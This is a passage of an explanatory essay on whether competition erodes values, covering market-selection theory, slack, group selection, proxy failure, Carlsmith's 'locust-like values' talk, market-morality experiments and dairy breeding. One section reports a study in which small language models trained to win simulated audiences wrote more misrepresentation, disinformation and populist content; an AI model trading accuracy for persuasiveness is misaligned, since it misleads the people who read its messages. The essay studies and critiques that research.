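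These theorems support the claim that competition selects for accuracy and patience, but not that it selects for every value a trader might hold. If two traders are equally patient and accurate, and one buys paintings while the other buys racehorses, neither has an advantage in the market. The models also assume that people consume everything the economy produces, so when an impatient trader's share vanishes, someone more patient consumes what that trader would have consumed.

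Selection can even remove firms that maximise profit. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled firms with uncertain earnings whose owners want the largest expected stream of dividends, with later dividends counting for less. The owners do best by paying out everything above a certain reserve. Because the reserve never grows past that level, a long enough run of bad years eventually bankrupts the firm. Firms that pay out less have some chance of lasting forever, and after a long time nearly all the survivors are firms that did not maximise profit.

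Suppose a firm starts with a reserve of five units and each year has a 60 percent chance of gaining one unit and a 40 percent chance of losing one. If it pays out everything above five, it fails after 74 years on average. If it never pays out anything, it has an 87 percent chance of surviving forever. Such a firm would be useless to its owners, but firms that pay out only some of their surplus can also survive. Competition for profit over a short period therefore selects different firms from competition for survival over a long one, so anyone who claims that competition optimises a measure has to say over what period.

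### When slack helps a competitor win

A cash reserve is one form of slack, which competition removes in the textbook model. Alexander argues that some slack can produce stronger competitors. He imagines a planet of eyeless animals that could evolve an eye only by acquiring three parts in order. The complete eye would be a great advantage, but one or two parts are useless, and each part increases the food an animal needs by 1 percent. Under perfect competition, any animal with the first part loses to neighbours without it, so the eye never evolves.

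The replicator model makes this less absolute. Suppose there are ten million animals and each new part arises once in a million births. Mutation keeps producing animals with the first part, so they persist at one in 10,000. Animals with two parts are far rarer, at one in 200 million on average, and a complete eye appears about once in 20 million generations. If competition is ten times weaker, so that each part lowers fitness by only 0.1 percent, a complete eye appears a hundred times as often, about once in 200,000 generations. With no competition, an eye might appear, but nothing would favor its spread.

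Alexander finds the same pattern among people. In the strategy game Civilization, players who start next to each other must put everything into weapons, while a player alone on another continent can accept being 10 percent weaker next turn to be twice as strong ten turns later. When the players eventually meet, the isolated one wins. He says tariffs similarly protected Japanese carmakers from American rivals until the Japanese companies had developed better methods, though he invites correction from anyone who knows the history better. He also cites the laboratories of Xerox and Bell, which invented the graphical interface and the transistor, respectively, while their owners held near-monopolies.

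A commenter on *Studies On Slack* objected that the disadvantageous steps between having no eye and having one are the smaller problem. The larger one is that evolution can change hundreds of thousands of things at each step, and almost every path leads nowhere useful. Real partial eyes matter because their small benefits guide evolution towards better ones, and an animal with unlimited slack but no such guidance would never evolve an eye. The commenter thinks Bell and Xerox succeeded mostly because they aimed their research at things their businesses could use. Others replied that the laboratories had hired people with good judgement and then left them fairly free. On either account, slack helps when a better design exists and there is some guidance towards it, which supports moderate competition rather than none.

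Shocks favor slack more directly. In another of Alexander's examples, a solar flare once an eon kills every animal without a magnetic shield, and a shield lowers fitness by 1 percent. Unshielded animals take over between flares, so almost the whole population dies in the next one. Suppose 99 percent of the animals have shields just after a flare. After a hundred generations without another flare, 97 percent still do. After a thousand, fewer than one in 200 do. Shields therefore stay common only if flares are frequent, even though a shield saves an animal's life whenever a flare comes.

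This fits Mowshowitz's view that collapse and outside threats stop competition from using up everything. A commenter on his post summarised the idea as a balance between steady conditions, which favour the most competitive, and shocks, which favour those with the most slack, especially if the shocks are frequent, large and varied. Another commenter pointed to contests on different timescales. A company that spends a little of its surplus on research loses slightly this year but may win over twenty years. With enough overlapping timescales, the result may hardly look like competition.

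But slack helps someone survive an emergency only if they can use it then. A baker with savings and spare hours can get through a month without flour, but one who has spent the same money on stained glass can't, and may have to sell it. The first commenter added that anything people can permanently give up during a temporary shock is very much at risk. Shocks therefore protect reserves and flexibility, but protect art or kindness only when these are useful in a crisis. A third reader suggested that over a long enough time, selection between societies could favour one that has given up most of what people value for resilience.

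### Selection between groups

If one animal relaxed alone, the others would replace it, so Alexander describes slack as a problem of group selection, in which groups compete as well as the individuals inside them. A value can become less common within every group and still become more common overall. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, and a costly value is held by 80 members of the first and 20 of the second. A generation later, the holders' share has fallen to 79 percent in the first group and 19 percent in the second, but the first group has grown to 150 members while the second still has 100. Holders now make up 55 percent of everyone, up from 50 percent. The gain lasts only while the groups stay different, because the holders' share keeps falling within each group.

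Rules can stop that internal loss. The cells of an animal share genes for defences against cancer, such as an immune system that kills cells that multiply too fast. Alexander thinks laws and company policies can do the same for people by punishing individuals who cheat, and that groups with good rules tend to beat groups with bad ones. Foxes have no such rules, so they keep breeding too fast.

Alexander sometimes oversimplifies the evidence. He says that when researchers selected groups of insects that kept their numbers low, the insects became cannibals instead of having fewer young. A commenter who checked the 1976 study of these beetles found that some groups did become more cannibalistic, but others took longer to mature or laid fewer eggs. So selection between groups can produce restraint, but the form it takes is hard to predict. The same commenter doubted Alexander's suggestion that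 competition between universities favoured tenure, since many universities are centuries older than tenure and teachers won it by organising.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account of when selection at one level limits damage at another. The damage, which the paper calls proxy failure, occurs when a regulator rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for its goal and the proxy then drifts away from that goal. For example, in 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi wanted fewer rats, so they paid for dead ones, and later paid one cent for each tail. Soon people saw live rats without tails in the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the money. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats.

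According to John and colleagues, pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and they can raise it in many ways that don't serve the goal, even if nobody cheats deliberately. Their examples of regulators include peahens, which choose mates by plumage, and the brain's system for deciding what to do next. Addictive drugs mislead that system by raising dopamine directly. They suggest that more complex systems are more likely to fail, but call this a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

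Pressure on a proxy doesn't always make it fail. A proxy can inflate without losing its meaning, as when every student's grade rises but the best students still have the highest grades. John and colleagues also argue that divergence stays limited when the regulator is itself under selection. A peahen that chooses mates by a misleading signal has weaker chicks, so her way of choosing dies out. A company whose bonus scheme ruins its products loses customers to companies with better schemes. John and colleagues expect failure to be lasting and extensive where regulators face little such pressure, as in some human institutions.

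So although slack protects the bakers' free time, it also lets a regulator keep using a bad measure. Competition between companies can be expected to correct a bonus scheme that reduces the company's profit, but not one that raises profit at the expense of the workers' evenings. John and colleagues treat the market as a regulator, with profit as its proxy and general prosperity and well-being as its goal. Competition would correct that proxy only if whole economies competed and those where profit came at the expense of well-being lost. That might happen slowly, if people move away or copy their neighbours' laws, but an economy can also beat its rivals while its people live badly.

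### Values that want only to expand

The strongest version of the argument from selection concerns the very distant future. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) assumes that AI systems do nearly all work and reliably pursue whatever values their owners give them, and asks whether some values would still lose to others. He separates the work from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard can protect their children without being good at fighting. Similarly, people who can't compete as workers might still have values that compete well.

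Carlsmith also separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* treats as one. In an arms race, every side would prefer smaller arsenals, so all of them would gain from a binding agreement. A harder problem arises when one side's values give it an advantage and it is content with the result, so its opponents have nothing to offer it in exchange for restraint.

An optimist can reply that good values need not be a disadvantage, because whoever holds them can copy the winning strategy. The AI researcher Paul Christiano named this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. For example, an agent that wants as much happiness as possible and one that wants as many paperclips as possible could both start by gathering resources in the same way and equally fast, and differ only in what they finally make. In the replicator model, the better value then carries no fitness disadvantage,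 so selection favors neither agent.

The copying works only for values that can be postponed. Someone who wants to fill distant galaxies with happy people can put it off for a very long time, but a baker who gives up rest until the competition is over will never rest, because competition among the bakeries never ends. The reply therefore holds much better for plans about what to do after winning than for anything people have to enjoy along the way.

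Carlsmith describes several other ways it can fail. Agents who refuse to lie or steal may lose to agents who don't. The most effective strategy may itself involve suffering or tyranny, which would deter only agents who object to them. People who want to protect fragile human bodies have to defend something their rivals don't have. Agents who don't care whether their successors share their values can skip the work of ensuring it, and agents who don't stop to reflect may be faster.

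His most extreme example is an agent with what he calls locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An agent that wants paperclips would not burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner, because it needs the galaxy to make paperclips. An agent with locust-like values would, and it has no reason to agree to stop, because it wants to burn the galaxy. The paperclip agent can't copy this winning strategy without destroying the resources it was competing for.

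How much that 1 percent matters depends on whether the advantage compounds. In the replicator model it does, and a tiny minority becomes nearly everyone in 914 generations. But suppose two civilisations expand towards each other from opposite ends of a region, one of them 1 percent faster. If neither can take territory the other has settled, the slower one keeps 49.75 percent of the distance. A reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at perhaps 80 percent, and estimated that ignoring the locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average. Carlsmith finds other people's confidence about whether defence is easier surprising. The reader also thought a race to launch first could do comparable damage by penalising anyone who waits to reflect.

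Members of the audience questioned whether the example was fair. Having fewer scruples or less to protect could give good values an advantage over some bad ones, as well as the reverse. Carlsmith agreed that he was free to choose the rival with the greatest advantage, and that a real process may never produce it. He also denied that competitiveness is a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, selection may produce no final winner. But he expects some pull towards locust-like values even if nobody starts with them, because agents who come to want power for its own sake may gain a slight advantage over those who want it for something else.

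Even a world of locusts might not be worthless. To cross space and defeat clever rivals, locusts would probably have to be highly intelligent and keep learning. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether any mind that models itself and the world well enough is also conscious. If so, competition would preserve consciousness, without which almost everyone would consider the world worthless. He is more doubtful that pleasure would survive, or kindness to the weak, since cooperation is most useful between parties who can help each other. A locust world might also contain a great deal of suffering. He compares it to nature, whose value people already disagree about, and thinks the chance that it would be very bad is too high to accept.

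Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require people to limit competition, at least by preventing locust-like values from arising or gaining power. He also finds this frightening, because an authority able to do it everywhere could become tyrannical or stop learning. John and colleagues' argument gives a reason to share that fear. An authority with no rivals would be a regulator under no selection, so no competitor would replace it if it pursued its purpose through a bad measure.

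## What controlled experiments have found

Experimenters can randomly assign people to compete or to decide alone, then compare what each group gives up. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much beforehand, so a large gap between them probably comes from the set-up. Researchers disagree mostly about which part of the set-up is responsible, because turning a private choice into a competition usually changes several things at once.

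### Mice, money and bargaining

In May 2012, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran an experiment in Bonn in which 787 people could earn up to €20 by letting a laboratory mouse die. They published it in 2013 as *Morals and Markets*. The mice were real, left over from animal research, and would have died unless a participant saved them. Before choosing, participants watched a video of mice suffocating in gas.

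In one group, 124 people each decided alone whether to take €10 or save a mouse. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, a second group of 72 people worked in pairs, with a seller who had a mouse and a buyer bargaining over how to split €20. The mouse died if they agreed, and neither got any money if they didn't. In a third setting, seven buyers and nine sellers could all trade with one another.

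Of those who decided alone, 46% took the money. Among the sellers, 72% accepted €10 or less when trading in pairs, and 76% did so in the larger market. According to the abstract, reprinted by Faunalytics (2015), the price of a mouse's life fell steeply in the larger market, but the setting made little difference for goods with no moral significance. Falk and Szech concluded that trading in a market lowers people's moral standards. In the University of Bonn's announcement, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk said that people in large markets can excuse a trade on the grounds that somebody else will make it if they don't.

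Only 36 sellers bargained in pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 43 points for the 26-point gap.

In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2014) accepted Falk and Szech's data but argued that the "market" and "non-market" labels should be swapped. A shopper who chooses between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate faces fixed prices and doesn't bargain, just like the people in the experiment who decided alone. On this view, the experiment found stronger morals in the market than outside it. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) disagree that deciding alone represents a market, because someone who decides alone has no competitors and doesn't affect what other traders get.

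Neither label matters much to the question of what competition does, because two people bargaining over €20 also have no rivals. Only the larger market had rival traders, and the share of sellers who gave up the mouse was just 4 percentage points higher there than in pairs. The falling price is also weak evidence of declining morals, because nine sellers facing seven buyers will push down the price of almost anything. Sutter and colleagues found that supply and demand determine prices equally well whether or not a trade harms a third party.

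Breyer and Weimann's second objection was that the number of deaths matters more than what people say they would accept. The share of mice that died hardly differed between the settings, at 45.9% when people decided alone and 47.7% when they bargained in pairs. Falk and Szech argued that this still showed a decline in values, because a trade needs two willing people. They reasoned that if values had stayed the same, only 45.9% of 45.9%, or 21.1%, of the mice should have died. Breyer and Weimann replied that someone who would accept €4 can trade with someone who insists on €16.

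Their arithmetic is right. Two people can always agree if each would accept €10 or less, as in 21% of pairs, and never if each wants more than €10, as in 29%. Whether the other half can agree depends on exactly how much each person wants. If every possible deal goes through, the death rate could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 71% without anyone's values changing, and the observed rate is in the middle of that range.

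Their third objection was that the settings differed in too many ways. They differed in whether the price was fixed or negotiable, whether one person or two were responsible, and whether people made one decision that certainly counted or ten of which only one would count.

### One decision or ten

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) tested the last of these differences. Students in Zurich chose between up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves and a donation of 60 francs, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In some sessions, pairs had three minutes to agree on how to split the 20 francs, and agreeing cancelled the donation. In others, one member of each pair decided alone which splits to accept. Some students did this once, others ten times. The table gives the share who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

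| | One round | Ten rounds, counting each person's lowest price | Ten rounds, counting each person's median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Falk and Szech had in effect compared the first cell of the top row with the middle cell of the bottom row. The same comparison gives nearly the same gap here, but the gap almost disappears when both groups play the same number of rounds. Bartling and colleagues concluded that repetition rather than bargaining had lowered the students' standards.

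Part of the effect of repetition comes from how answers are counted. Someone whose answers vary over ten rounds has ten chances to name a low price. Of the 98 people who decided alone ten times, 41 gave the same answer every time, and 41.5% of them would accept 10 francs or less, about the same share as in a single round. Among the other 57, the share was 89.5% when counted by each person's lowest price and 42.1% when counted by their highest. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some people treat one generous choice as permission to be selfish later.

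The 604 students in these four treatments were too few to rule out a moderate effect of bargaining, since the margin of error on each comparison is about 12 to 14 percentage points. Bartling and colleagues say that neither experiment provides evidence that markets erode morals, but that they have not shown that markets never do.

### Traders whom others can replace

In these bargaining experiments, a person who refused to trade could usually prevent some harm. Ziegler and colleagues point out that this is rare in large markets. An airline passenger who stays home for the climate's sake may only free a seat for someone else. The researchers therefore varied how much difference one person's refusal could make. Each trade in their experiment earned the traders money and cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines.

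In one market, each participant could trade a single unit. In a second, everyone could trade three units, but the market was three times as large, so refusing to trade still affected the outcome. In a third, any one participant could make every trade the market allowed. Other participants made the same choices alone, as many times as the traders did, which avoids the problem in Falk and Szech's design.

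The first two markets somewhat reduced people's concern for the donations. In the third, the amount of trade was statistically indistinguishable from what would be expected if people cared only about money. When the gain was tiny and the harm relatively large, 83% of participants in the third market tried to trade, compared with 16% in the first and 32% in the second.

There were two plausible explanations for the selfish trading. A few unscrupulous traders could have taken over the market, or most people could have stopped holding back because refusing seemed pointless. To distinguish between these, Ziegler and colleagues formed groups made up entirely of people with average scruples, who knew that the others were like them. These groups traded just as selfishly, so the effect didn't depend on a few unscrupulous traders. In another test, participants traded more after information from earlier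 sessions led them to expect more trading from the others. Both results support the second explanation.

Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to the narrow claim, because competition pushed a value outside the contest about as far down as it could go. But the process differed from the one on Alexander's island of rats, because people with scruples acted on them less instead of dying out or going bankrupt. They still believed that trading was wrong, and on average rated it about equally inappropriate in all three markets. This leaves more room for coordination than the island does, since people who disapprove of what they are doing may support a rule against it. Ziegler and colleagues also cite an experiment in which traders often punished others for immoral trades when they had the opportunity.

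### When buyers can pay to avoid harm

The traders in those experiments could not offer a harmless version of the same good. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) let sellers in a laboratory market either make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more and reduce the harm. Buyers could then choose between products.

In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers consistently preferred to avoid the harm, and responsible products sold at a higher price. Both harmful and harmless products stayed on the market. In an earlier version of the study, Bartling and Weber (2013) reported that responsible behaviour generally persisted when more sellers competed and when buyers had limited information.

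Competition did reduce responsible choices somewhat. Ziegler and colleagues report that Swiss buyers made the responsible choice 14 percentage points less often in the market than when they decided alone, though not every statistical analysis found the difference significant. The gap was larger in China. According to a 2014 summary from the Tinbergen Institute, Swiss and Chinese participants showed the same concern for others outside the market, but harmful production was significantly more common in the Chinese markets. So how people behave alone does not reliably predict how much concern for others they will show when they trade, even under identical rules.

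In a later experiment of this kind, Bartling, Valero and Weber gave some buyers more money than others, and those with higher incomes bought a larger share of responsible products. We would expect this result if slack protects values, though here the buyers had the slack, not the producers.

The finding about extra sellers fits the theory of markets, in which sellers compete on whatever buyers can see and will pay for. The finding about limited information is more surprising, because competition usually does a poor job of protecting qualities that buyers can't see. Perhaps some sellers had scruples of their own and could act on them, since a seller in a laboratory doesn't lose a livelihood by earning a little less.

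### Forty-five experiments on one question

By 2020, researchers had found a large effect, a small effect and no effect, depending on the design. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, measured how much the design matters. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, with one group that competed and one that didn't. They chose 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and 45 teams delivered working software. In January 2022, Huber and colleagues randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the 45 experiments, about 400 to each.

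The teams interpreted the question in very different ways:

- One had participants solve puzzles for five minutes and report their own scores for pay. In the competitive version, reporting a higher score than a random opponent earned a bonus, and the measure of immorality was how much people exaggerated.
- Another had people position sliders on a screen, with a £10 prize for the best of 25 in the competitive version. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.
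- A third gave out symbolic medals for encoding words, then let people raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

Huber and colleagues measured effects in standard deviations, the typical distance between a person's behaviour and the average. Competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144. This effect is very small. A randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. Falk and Szech found a larger gap between people deciding alone and people bargaining in pairs. By a standard conversion, it is about 0.6 standard deviations, or seven times as large.

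The results also varied widely between experiments. Seven of the 45 gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made behaviour worse, and two gave at least suggestive evidence that it made behaviour better. Chance explains only about a quarter of the differences between the results. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 3 out of 10 designs like these.

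This variation limits what any single experiment can establish. Huber and colleagues calculate that one randomly chosen design would typically give a result between −0.48 and 0.31. Even with unlimited participants, the range would shrink only to between −0.42 and 0.25, because adding participants makes the estimate more precise only for the design being tested. One large, well-run study can therefore find that competition does harm while another, equally good, finds a benefit.

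The premise Sacrifice predicts that competition does more harm where immoral behaviour helps people win. Immoral behaviour helped people win in 26 of the designs, such as the one with exaggerated scores, but not in the other 19, such as the one with the donation to charity. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds of design, although they caution that 45 designs are too few to detect one reliably. So the experiments provide some evidence that competition makes people behave slightly worse, but they don't show that people sacrificed morality to win.

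Even the small average is uncertain. The teams rated each other's designs before seeing any data, and the better-rated half gave no clear evidence of an effect. In four designs, people dropped out of the two groups at noticeably different rates, and allowing for this reduces the estimate to 0.066. All the experiments took place online between strangers, so effects in workplaces or laboratories could be larger or smaller.

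### Language models that compete for an audience

With AI language models, researchers can observe the training that produces a more competitive agent. In *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title comes from Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

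For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different biographies, each of whom picked a favourite. El and Zou trained the writing model to produce more messages like the majority's choice. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both messages. El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items for each task, and used GPT-4o to check every message for harmful content.

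The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference to the audience.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Share of messages with harmful content, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
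| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging unsafe acts: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouraging unsafe acts: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Across both kinds of training, harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

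Llama's social media posts were an exception. They became more popular while their disinformation fell by 15% with one kind of training and 29% with the other, so winning did not require more of it. Qwen's sales pitches were another exception, because misrepresentation rose by 57% and 40% but the audience liked the pitches hardly any better than before. If harmful content can rise with almost no gain in popularity, some of the increase elsewhere may also be a side effect of training rather than necessary for winning. El and Zou could have tested this by training a third set of models on messages picked at random, but they compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Falk and Szech's design has a similar weakness, because bargaining and repetition changed together.

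El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training runs of Llama. The run that produced the sales gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. The social media figures are correctly paired.

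The percentages can also make small changes look large. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more messages in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the messages three times, and two checks gave a rate of 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other check. A reader of Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) complained of "spurious precision" in the published figures, which is a fair criticism of this one. The increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media is much better supported. All three checks found disinformation in less than 2% of posts before training and in more than 4.6% afterwards.

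El and Zou used GPT-4o to judge whether messages were harmful, so the results depend on the questions they asked it. A message counted as disinformation if it contained any number missing from the source, even if the number was true. It counted as populist if it used phrases such as "the system is broken", which some voters might consider a fair comment. GPT-4o's verdicts matched human ones on 88 of the 100 messages El and Zou checked. But half of those messages were harmful, whereas harmful messages were rare in most of the tasks. If GPT-4o wrongly flags even 1% of harmless sales pitches, those errors would account for much of the misrepresentation it found.

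El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Training again made the messages more popular, and misrepresentation and populism rose by 18% and 19% on average. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. Harmful content rose in 13 of the 20 comparisons, compared with 18 in the original experiment. El and Zou conclude that the effect is real but depends on the audience and the type of harm.

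El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on people. Thirty-eight participants read pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its win rate with the simulated buyers. The statistical test probably overstates the certainty of this result, because it treats the choices as independent although each person made about 25 of them. The result is still good evidence that the simulation predicts what persuades people at first sight, but it doesn't show what happens when buyers find out that the case isn't silicone. Neither the simulated buyers nor the participants could check the claims, so accuracy was a hidden quality. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know more and punish false claims.

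### From ten rounds to the long run

All these experiments were short. The sessions in Zurich lasted an hour or an hour and a half, and El and Zou's models went through their training data only once. Experiments this short can show whether competition makes behaviour better or worse at first, and roughly by how much, but predicting where a long competition would end also requires knowing whether the change continues.

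The Zurich experiment provides a little evidence on gradual change, because students faced the same choice in ten successive rounds. The share who would give up the donation stayed roughly level from the first round to the last, both for those who bargained and for those who decided alone. But ten rounds are far too few to reveal slow selection. In the replicator model, a value with a 1% disadvantage eventually almost disappears, but ten generations only reduce its share from 50% to 47.5%. An experiment would need about 6,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small, and Bartling and colleagues had about 100.

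This kind of selection couldn't operate in the Zurich experiment, because every participant received 15 francs for coming and nobody had to leave the market for earning too little. The experiment measured how people respond to bargaining, while Alexander's argument is mainly about who remains after others drop out.

A large immediate effect doesn't reliably predict the end point either. The traders in Ziegler and colleagues' study reached the selfish level of trade within one experiment, but over several years people in a real market might pass a law, boycott the product or move to another trade. Longer competition could therefore remove values that survived in the laboratory, or restore some that didn't. To observe the end point directly, someone would have to apply the same criterion for many generations and let only the winners reproduce.

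## What breeding animals for one trait has done

For decades, livestock breeders have chosen which animals reproduce, often by one explicit measure such as milk yield or body weight, and researchers have recorded what happens to other traits. The process resembles the replicator model, except that the breeder decides which types multiply. The results test the premise Sacrifice, that strong optimisation of one thing sacrifices what it leaves out. Because breeders impose the criterion, the results can't show that a free market would select as strongly, or for anything so simple.

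### How selection on one trait changes another

The breeder's equation predicts how far a trait moves when breeders select for it. *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females* applies it to beef cattle in this form:

*R* = *i* × *h*² × σ.

*R* is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. The intensity *i* is how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above the average candidate. The heritability *h*² is the share of the variation between animals that comes from their genes, and σ is the trait's standard deviation.

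Selection also moves traits that nobody is selecting for, which geneticists call a correlated response. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the formula

*CR* = *i* × *h*₁ × *h*₂ × *r* × σ₂.

The subscript 1 marks the selected trait and 2 the other trait, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the square roots of their heritabilities. The genetic correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the genes that raise one trait also raise the other. The other trait falls if *r* is negative, rises if it is positive, and does not change if it is zero.

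Suppose breeders select cows for milk alone and keep the best 38%, which gives a selection intensity of about 1. If yield has a heritability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1,500 kg, it rises by 1 × 0.25 × 1,500 = 375 kg per generation. If the time a cow takes to conceive after calving has a heritability of 0.04, a standard deviation of 60 days and a genetic correlation of 0.3 with yield, it increases by 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 60 = 1.8 days per generation. After ten generations, if none of these numbers changed, cows would give 3,750 kg more milk and take 18 days longer to conceive.

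Equally intense selection for quick conception alone would shorten the delay by 1 × 0.04 × 60 = 2.4 days per generation, so undoing four generations of damage would take three generations. Breeders can make faster progress by judging each bull on the records of many daughters, but a trait with low heritability is still harder to repair than to damage by accident.

Two traits can be genetically correlated because one gene affects both, or because their genes lie close together on a chromosome and calves usually inherit them together. Rauw and colleagues also draw on a theory of limited resources, in which energy an animal uses to make milk can't go to its body reserves or its defences against disease. They expect traits outside the breeding goal to lose resources first, which is very close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes. But under the same theory, both traits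 can improve if the animal's total resources grow, for instance through better feed or a larger appetite.

The formula's prediction is less severe than the theorem's, because a breeder can only choose among existing animals, and the other traits change in different ways depending on their genes.

### Holsteins before and after 2003

The best-documented case is the Holstein, the black-and-white dairy cow. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that annual milk yield per cow in the United States rose from 6,309 kg in 1964 to 11,324 kg in 2004. Over the same period, the time cows took to conceive increased by about 30 days.

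Feeding, housing and farm routines also changed in those forty years, so the national figures alone can't establish the cause. Since 1964, the University of Minnesota had kept a herd of Holsteins without any genetic selection, alongside a herd selected for high yield and managed in the same way. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected cows, while the selected cows gave more milk and became less fertile, as cows did nationally. No breeder was trying to make cows less fertile, so the decline was almost certainly a side effect of selecting for yield.

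Ma and colleagues then compared the animals' DNA. Forty years of selection had noticeably changed the frequency of about 40% of the genetic markers they examined. The affected regions contained or lay near 198 genes with known roles in fertility. In those regions, variants that raised milk yield tended to lower fertility more than they did elsewhere in the genome. This supports the idea that variants harmful to fertility spread because they were associated with higher milk yield. But any large part of the genome would probably contain many genes with some role in fertility, so the Minnesota herds are stronger evidence.

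American breeders first widened their goal in 1994, when the national evaluations added productive life, the length of time a cow stays in the milking herd, and an indicator of udder infection. In 2003 they added daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that conceive in each 21-day cycle. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding now calculates these evaluations and combines the traits into a selection index, a weighted sum that ranks animals by expected lifetime profit. According to the council's *Impact on U.S. Dairy*, the fall in pregnancy rate slowed after 1994 and began to reverse in the early 2000s, but Ma and colleagues describe a nearly straight decline until 2004, so the date of the turn is a little uncertain.

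Milk yield kept rising, from an average of about 13,000 pounds (5,900 kg) a year in 1960 to 28,000 pounds (12,700 kg) now, according to the council. Yield and fertility can both improve because the genetic correlation between them is far from −1. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* reports an estimate of −0.18 between pregnancy rate and protein yield. If both traits follow bell curves, about 22% of animals then have better than average genes for both, compared with 25% if the traits were unrelated. Breeders can find plenty of these animals, but ranking by yield alone doesn't distinguish them from high-yielding animals with poor fertility.

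Every five years the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding compares the average genetic merit of cows born five years apart. The table gives the last two comparisons for Holsteins, from Norman et al. (2020) and the council's *April 2025* (2025). The figures are for the genetic merit a cow passes on to her offspring, which is half her own.

| Trait | Cows born 2015 compared with 2010 | Cows born 2020 compared with 2015 |
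|---|---|---|
| Milk yield | +492 pounds | +752 pounds |
| Productive life | +1.86 months | +2.31 months |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | +0.24 points | −0.21 points |

Other evidence points against reading the last figure as a relapse. The 2025 comparison also shows genetic improvement in conception at each insemination and in resistance to mastitis, a painful udder infection. The cows' actual pregnancy rate rose by 0.72 points, while they gave 793 pounds more milk. Using its model, the council attributed the rise in pregnancy rate to better management, which it estimated had more than offset worse genes.

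That model wrongly assumed that every farmer waits 50 days after a calving before trying to breed the cow again, with 20 days' grace. If a farmer deliberately waited 80 days, healthy cows would look less fertile than they were. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) reports that a review began in 2024, partly because genetic trends were moving in unexpected directions for traits that farmers were selecting heavily. The revised model, in use since August 2026, accounts for each herd's own waiting period and shows a clearer upward trend in Holstein fertility. The Council's *August 2026 Evaluation Recap* (2026) reports that the average pregnancy rate score of Holstein bulls rose by 1.22 points between the April and August calculations, and links the increase to the new method. That increase is almost six times as large as the apparent five-year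 decline in the table, so the decline deserves little weight.

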